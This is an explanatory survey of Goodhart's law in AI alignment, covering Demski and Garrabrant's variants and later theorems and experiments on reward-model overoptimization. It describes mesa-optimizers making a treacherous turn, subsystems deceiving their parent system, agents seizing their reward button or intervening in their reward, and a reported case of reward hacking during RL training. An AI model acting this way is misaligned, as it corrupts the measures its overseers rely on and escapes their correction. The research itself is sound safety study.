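Demski and Garrabrant illustrate causal Goodhart with a person who carries an umbrella to try to make it rain. They write that an agent can avoid this mistake only by getting counterfactuals right, which means correctly judging what would happen if it acted differently.

Evaluating actions is harder for an embedded agent than for an agent outside its environment, because its own choice is one of the facts it reasons about. If it knows that it will not take an action, the usual formula for the action's expected value divides zero by zero. Reasoning by proof can also fail. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between $5 and $10 by looking for proofs about what each choice would yield. Given enough time, it proves that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the program does not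 take the $10, and in logic a false premise implies anything.

A successor adds the problem of Vingean reflection, because the initial agent has to judge consequences that include the successor's future decisions. Even with a correct theory of counterfactuals, the initial agent is not guaranteed to learn which actions work unless realizability holds.

A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* proposed using several proxies when the causes are uncertain, as a partial remedy. For example, umbrellas and wet streets are both proxies for rain. Making it rain would raise both measures, whereas handing out umbrellas would raise only one. Demski replied that uncertainty does not by itself push an agent to satisfy every candidate goal. An agent unsure whether its goal is paperclips or staples may make only whichever is more efficient. The commenter accepted this, but thought that intervening on a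 true cause would usually raise more of the correlated measures than other interventions would. This is plausible when there is no adversary, though the commenter did not know how to demonstrate it.

### Adversaries that come from the search

Demski and Garrabrant argue that adversarial Goodhart can affect an agent that builds its own helper, even when no one else is trying to exploit the proxy. They reason that a rich enough space of possible solutions is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies. A powerful enough search can find these even if nobody put them there.

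An agent's search can produce adversaries without looking for them. Suppose the agent searches a large space of programs for one that performs well on a set of tests. Some programs will themselves search for ways to achieve goals, and may perform well for that reason. Their goals have to be useful in the tests but can differ from the agent's, because a program that had to carry out the original search in full would save no work. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a search for something that makes pizza might produce an optimizer that enjoys kneading dough. Evolution similarly selected organisms for reproduction and produced animals that want many other things.

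Such a program, or "mesa-optimizer", may realize that it is being selected. It then has a motive for the treacherous turn that Garrabrant described and becomes the second agent that adversarial Goodhart requires.

More testing may not expose a flaw in a successor. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who wants a program that only ever prints 1 but who cannot understand code, so can judge programs only by running them. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain about a program, the tester would have to wait longer than the longest such delay among programs of the same length, and that delay grows faster than any computable function of the length. This is a worst case, but they show that averaging over all programs of a given length does not remove the problem.

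The same difficulty can arise inside a single agent. An agent that builds houses may create a subsystem to build stairs. If the subsystem's only goal is to build stairs, it may work against the rest of the house. If its goal is to convince the larger system that the stairs are good, it has a reason to deceive that system. Demski and Garrabrant think careful design might prevent this in subsystems that an agent creates deliberately. But an agent cannot plan every part of a problem it does not yet know how to solve, so at some point it has to search for a solution.

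In 2019 Demski suggested that overcoming adversarial Goodhart seems to require some randomness, as in games where a predictable player loses. A quantilizer provides this randomness, but choosing randomly from a distribution that already contains many adversaries would not be safe.

### The order in which the variants appear

Demski and Garrabrant say that as optimization power increases, the variants tend to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They do not argue for the whole sequence, but much of it follows from the mechanisms. Any selection by an imperfect proxy produces regressional error, and one misguided intervention is enough for causal Goodhart. Extremal Goodhart requires a search that reaches unusual cases, and a search produces its own adversaries only once it is strong enough to find other optimizers.

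The order is less reliable for causal Goodhart, which depends on whether the agent intervenes, not on how hard it searches. An agent that only selects could meet extremal Goodhart first. Outside adversaries can also exploit a weak optimizer, as when a basketball player lies to a coach about their height. Even so, the rough order suggests a risk in testing weaker versions of a successor before building the full one. Those tests may reveal regressional and causal failures, but fixing them would provide little information about the failures that come later.

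### Wireheading and stable pointers to value

A successor that optimized *G* itself would avoid all these failures, so Demski and Garrabrant ask whether it could use its greater intelligence to work out what *G* is. Suppose that AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever it does something they like. AIXI could learn what pleases them, but it would get more reward by taking control of the button, a failure called wireheading. Putting the button inside the agent, in a box that punishes tampering, does not remove the incentive, because an agent that understands the box still gains by taking it over.

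The agent can solve this part of the problem by using the box as it is now to evaluate the expected outcome of each plan, instead of predicting how much reward the box will issue. A plan to tamper with the box then has no special advantage, because the untampered box scores it. Daniel Dewey described agents of this kind in 2011 and called them observation-utility maximizers. In the royal analogy, an heir who judges plans by the tutor's standards, rather than by the marks the tutor will give, has no reason to bribe the tutor. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, similarly explains why he refuses to become a methamphetamine addict. He foresees that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and the people close to him, which is a bad outcome by his present values.

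Someone still has to specify the utility function in the box. Dewey proposed that the agent could learn it by starting with a range of possible utility functions and updating on what it observes. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, such an agent evaluates each possible future using the utility functions it would consider likely if that future came about. It may therefore gain by bringing about a future in which its goal is easier to satisfy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that has correctly learned to satisfy human preferences might give people a drug that makes them care only about taking the drug, because their preferences would then be easier to satisfy.

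Hibbard refuses his drug because he judges it by his current values, whereas this agent judges its drug by the values people will have afterward. Tying the agent to people's current values would prevent this, but would also stop it from following people who change their minds for good reasons.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) makes a related argument about an idealized agent that learns its goal from observations. A large reward might mean that something in the world satisfied the programmers, or that sending the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can rule out the second interpretation, so the agent has an incentive to intervene in its own reward.

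Demski and Garrabrant write that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked". They want a stable pointer to value, a way of referring to the initial agent's values that does not encourage the successor to tamper with them. Tom Everitt and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to take feedback about each state from other states, so that a corrupted state is not judged by its own feedback. But the initial agent may not know enough to give good feedback. Paul Christiano also offers a partial answer. He proposes making the initial agent more capable by simulating many copies of it in a large tree, each working on part of a problem. The copies would still have to avoid solving their parts by brute-force search, which could bring Goodhart's law back.

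In *Robust Delegation* (2018), Demski and Garrabrant left open whether wireheading was one of the four variants, a fifth, or something else. The 2020 version also leaves this open but adds two possible readings. Wireheading could be extremal Goodhart, because most actions that score extremely well on the proxy involve tampering, while typical actions don't. Or it could be causal Goodhart, because the agent's intervention breaks the correlation between the process for learning values and the behavior that people want. The causal reading fits the reward button better, since seizing the button changes the metric directly, as a teacher does by altering grades. The extremal reading helps explain why a weak successor might learn from the button as intended, while a more capable one finds a way to seize it.

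## Theorems and experiments on proxy optimization, 2020 to 2026

Demski and Garrabrant argued informally that a capable successor would turn small errors in a proxy into large losses. Other researchers have since proved theorems about when optimizing a proxy harms the goal, and have measured this harm in language models. The outcome depends less on the average size of the error than on how common very large errors are and whether they tend to occur where the goal is poorly met.

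### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy may omit something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a model they first published in 2020. They describe the world by a list of attributes. The goal *G* increases with every attribute, but the proxy *M* depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point an optimizer can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

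They prove that if the optimizer settles on a state that maximizes *M*, every attribute *M* omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute without reducing *M* and use the freed resources to increase one that *M* counts.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. *G* is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and quality in *M*. Suppose *M* is the sum of those two, each of which starts at 1, while diversity and well-being each start at 7, and nothing can fall below zero. *G* starts at 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and quality, *G* rises to 20, where all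 four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, where revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss can be arbitrarily large. They require that, for any level of *G*, the states that reach this level and are allowed by the available resources form a compact set, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the resources or drops *G* below the level. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing *M* will eventually push *G* below any chosen value.

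In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is a poor guide to when harm occurs. In Neth's example, *x* might be happiness and *y* beauty. The goal is *G* = *x* + *y*, the proxy is *M* = *x*, neither feature can be negative, and the limit on resources is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. Maximizing *M* drives *y* to 0 and *x* to about 4.25, so *G* ends at about 4.25 wherever the process begins. Optimization therefore lowers *G* if it starts at (3, 3), where *G* is 6, and raises *G* if it starts at (2, 2), where *G* is 4.

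Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The theorem guarantees harm only if *y* can fall far enough. If *y* could fall to −10, *G* would end at about −5.7, a large loss from either starting point. Neth also finds the condition too strict, because it excludes every goal whose value has a lower limit. If *G* ran from 0 to 1 but ranked states exactly as *x* + *y* does, compactness would fail, but maximizing *x* from (3, 3) would still lower *G*.

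Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance.* Every affordable state that maximizes *G* keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing *M* will then miss the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance.* Some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and every affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximizing *M* will then eventually leave *G* lower than it began.

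Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, since *G* is highest when *x* and *y* are both about 3.32. Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Because omitted features end at their minimum, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it is meant to explain. It is still useful because it shows that an initial agent would need to know how good its situation already is and how much of that depends on things it cannot measure. An agent in a bad situation may gain even from a crude proxy. Neth adds that these results concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm begins.

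Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the human revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes where a small change matters most. They prove that this improves *G* if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up. Neth objects that the human would have to measure every feature and its effect on *G*, and that someone who could do so would have little need for a proxy. A less demanding policy is to stop the system whenever *G* starts to fall. The human then only has to judge whether things are getting better or worse, but harm may appear late, and the system has to let people switch it off. Under both policies, the initial agent has to keep supervising, which limits the independence that made delegation worthwhile.

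### Light and heavy tails

The omitted-feature model is deterministic, but the model *M* = *G* + *X* from the 2017 classification has a random error, *X*. Garrabrant advised taking the option with the highest *M*. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this advice works for some distributions of *X* and fails for others.

They model optimization as accepting only options whose *M* exceeds a rising threshold. Suppose the error *X* is independent of *G*. If the probability of large errors falls faster than exponentially, as in a normal distribution, and *G* has no upper limit, the expected *G* of the accepted options grows without limit. If *X* is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of *G*, the expected *G* returns to its average over all options, so a very strong search does no better than picking at random.

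As a simplified example, suppose that *G* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that one option in 1,000 has an error of 10 while the rest have none. Options with *M* above 2 have an average *G* of about 2.3. Above 3, the average drops to 1.9 because faulty options make up more than 40% of those accepted. Above 5, nearly every accepted option is faulty, and the average is practically zero. Raising the threshold well above 10 would increase the average again, since no error is larger than 10. With heavy-tailed errors, the average would not recover in this way because even larger errors remain possible. An agent facing such errors should prefer a moderately high score to the highest one.

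El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar result by examining the correlation between *M* and *G* among the top-scoring options. As selection becomes stricter, this correlation falls very slowly if errors are normal, but can become negative if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than *G*. Their results suggest that a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.9 may be safe only for selecting roughly the top half of the options. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

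Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. They usually add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's choices have moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the error and *G* is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the original model.

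For example, suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a billion samples, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10,000. A policy that gives it once in a thousand samples raises the average reward by about 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Choosing the better of two samples has a KL divergence of 0.19. A KL penalty limits only an average over answers, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single answer can become. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% could therefore give the overrated answer at most once in 10 million samples.

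### Errors that depend on the goal

Light tails are not enough to protect the goal if the error depends on it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which *G* again has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Options with *G* between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other options have no error. The highest scores come almost entirely from the options with errors, because a large error is more common than an equally large *G*. The expected *G* therefore stops growing as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because among the options with errors, those with *G* near 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold.

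Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two cases without assuming independence. In one, *G* and *X* are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. For a high threshold *m*, the expected *G* of the accepted options is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

If *G* varies more than *X*, the expected value of *G* keeps rising with *m*, whatever their covariance. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, independent errors give an expected *G* of about 0.67*m*. A covariance of 0.25 lowers this to about 0.63*m*, and a covariance of −0.25 raises it to 0.75*m*. The correlation between *M* and *G* among the accepted options still falls toward zero, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a "benign" form of Goodhart's law.

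In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when *G* is small. *G* is never negative and averages 1 over all options. As the threshold rises, the expected *G* falls toward zero rather than returning to that average. With one setting of their formula, it is about 0.01 at a threshold of 10. A somewhat lighter tail reduces it to about 0.001, because a large error then requires an even smaller *G*. The example shows that knowing the error's tail is not enough to predict the outcome, although a single constructed case does not show that lighter tails are generally worse.

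### Experiments with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before most of these theorems existed. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used the scores of a large "gold" reward model as *G*. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, and used the proxies' scores as *M*. They then optimized for *M* by reinforcement learning and, separately, by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest *M*. With both methods, *G* rose and then fell while *M* kept rising.

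They measured optimization pressure by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted two formulas:

- Best-of-*n* sampling: *G* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *G* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*G* starts at zero, and α and β depend on the proxy model. *G* returns to zero at twice the peak distance under the best-of-*n* formula and at about 2.7 times the peak distance under the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so *G* declined less under strong optimization.

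Gao and colleagues also matched these terms to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. They linked α to regressional Goodhart, which makes *G* rise more slowly than *M*. Ordinary noise alone would never make *G* fall, so they attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, and they thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies. The match is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves and did not test each mechanism separately.

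When researchers decided how much search to apply, a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. A more capable successor could still be more dangerous, because it might search harder on its own.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of the benefit of revising the proxy. If developers train a new reward model at each of *k* equal stages, *G* increases by β*d* log *k*, assuming that α and β stay the same. This offsets part of the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute to extremal Goodhart, but none of the loss they attribute to regressional Goodhart.

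Heavy-tailed errors could explain why *G* fell, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random text. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random text were heavy-tailed. The researchers also searched for text with extremely high scores. A policy that, 1% of the time, produced the best text they found would raise average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

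These results suggest light-tailed errors, although no one could search all possible texts for rare extremes. Kwa and colleagues think *G* fell in the earlier experiments because the error depended on *G*. They suggest that the features that mislead a reward model may also make an answer worse. They also acknowledge that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

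Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of human feedback, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean formula for its effect. In their theoretical model, the gain in *G* over the original policy is at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pD*)})

Here *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *D* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the standard deviation of *G* across answers, and *p* is the probability that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, allowing more optimization no longer raises the limit, so developers should increase *K* only in proportion to the logarithm of *D*. More data raises the limit slowly. Ignoring *p* and the constants, doubling the limit would require increasing *D* from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

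This formula gives an upper bound on *G* but does not imply that *G* will decrease. Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that comes within a constant factor of the bound. The proxy equals the correct expected value of *G* given the data, so optimizing it harder never lowers the expected *G*. Demski and Garrabrant's advice to "just use Bayes" works here because the reasoner is assumed to know the true distribution of *G*, which a trained reward model is not guaranteed to know.

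Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest *G* that each proxy achieved closely followed √(log *D*), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were accurate and about 95% to 96% when random noise reversed a third of them. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to *D* or √*D*. The evidence against growth in proportion to log *D* is weaker, since log *D* fitted the results for the smallest proxy about equally well.

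### Reward hacking without a rival goal

Training can produce a system that exploits its proxy without producing the adversary that Demski and Garrabrant feared. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to exploit its reward during reinforcement learning and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments. It did not become broadly misaligned, and the behavior generalized to little more than seeking success or reward where these were fairly easy to get. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with different goals, and this model showed little sign of them. The result comes from one training setting, so other training might still produce such an agent.

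### When one learner should trust another

None of these theorems or experiments involves an agent designing its own successor. People choose the proxy and decide how to optimize it, and in the experiments a gold model provides the true *G*. An initial agent would have no gold model. The systems also don't pass a proxy on to systems they create, so the results are no evidence of whether errors accumulate over generations.

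Demski, now a research scientist at AFFINE, is working on a more direct model of trust between agents by studying when one logical inductor should trust another. Garrabrant and others developed logical induction, a theory of reasoning that Demski and Pace explain in *Logical Induction* by comparing it to a prediction market. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones that no one has yet proved. Its beliefs are good if finding a way to win bets against them would take too much computation. It does not have to know every consequence of its beliefs, which makes it a better model of an agent that cannot predict a more intelligent one.

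In Demski's project, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress by AI. He has given lower priority to updateless decision theory, which *Understanding Trust* relied on, because he wants a model closer to what happens at leading AI companies. In another description of his research, Demski starts with an agent that has to trust itself, which he calls a simpler but already difficult case. He argues that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately, which makes it harder to generalize from their past behavior. A theory of trust between inductors could help an initial agent decide when to rely on a successor's beliefs. But a logical inductor has no goals of its own, so the theory would need an account of goals before it could apply to a successor that optimizes the wrong proxy.

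The LessWrong post *What comes with cheap math?* describes its author's collaboration with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors. The two sent each other AI-generated summaries and their conversations with AI systems. The post's author wanted to check the results and rewrite them by hand before publishing, and expected a rough draft to take at least a couple more weeks.
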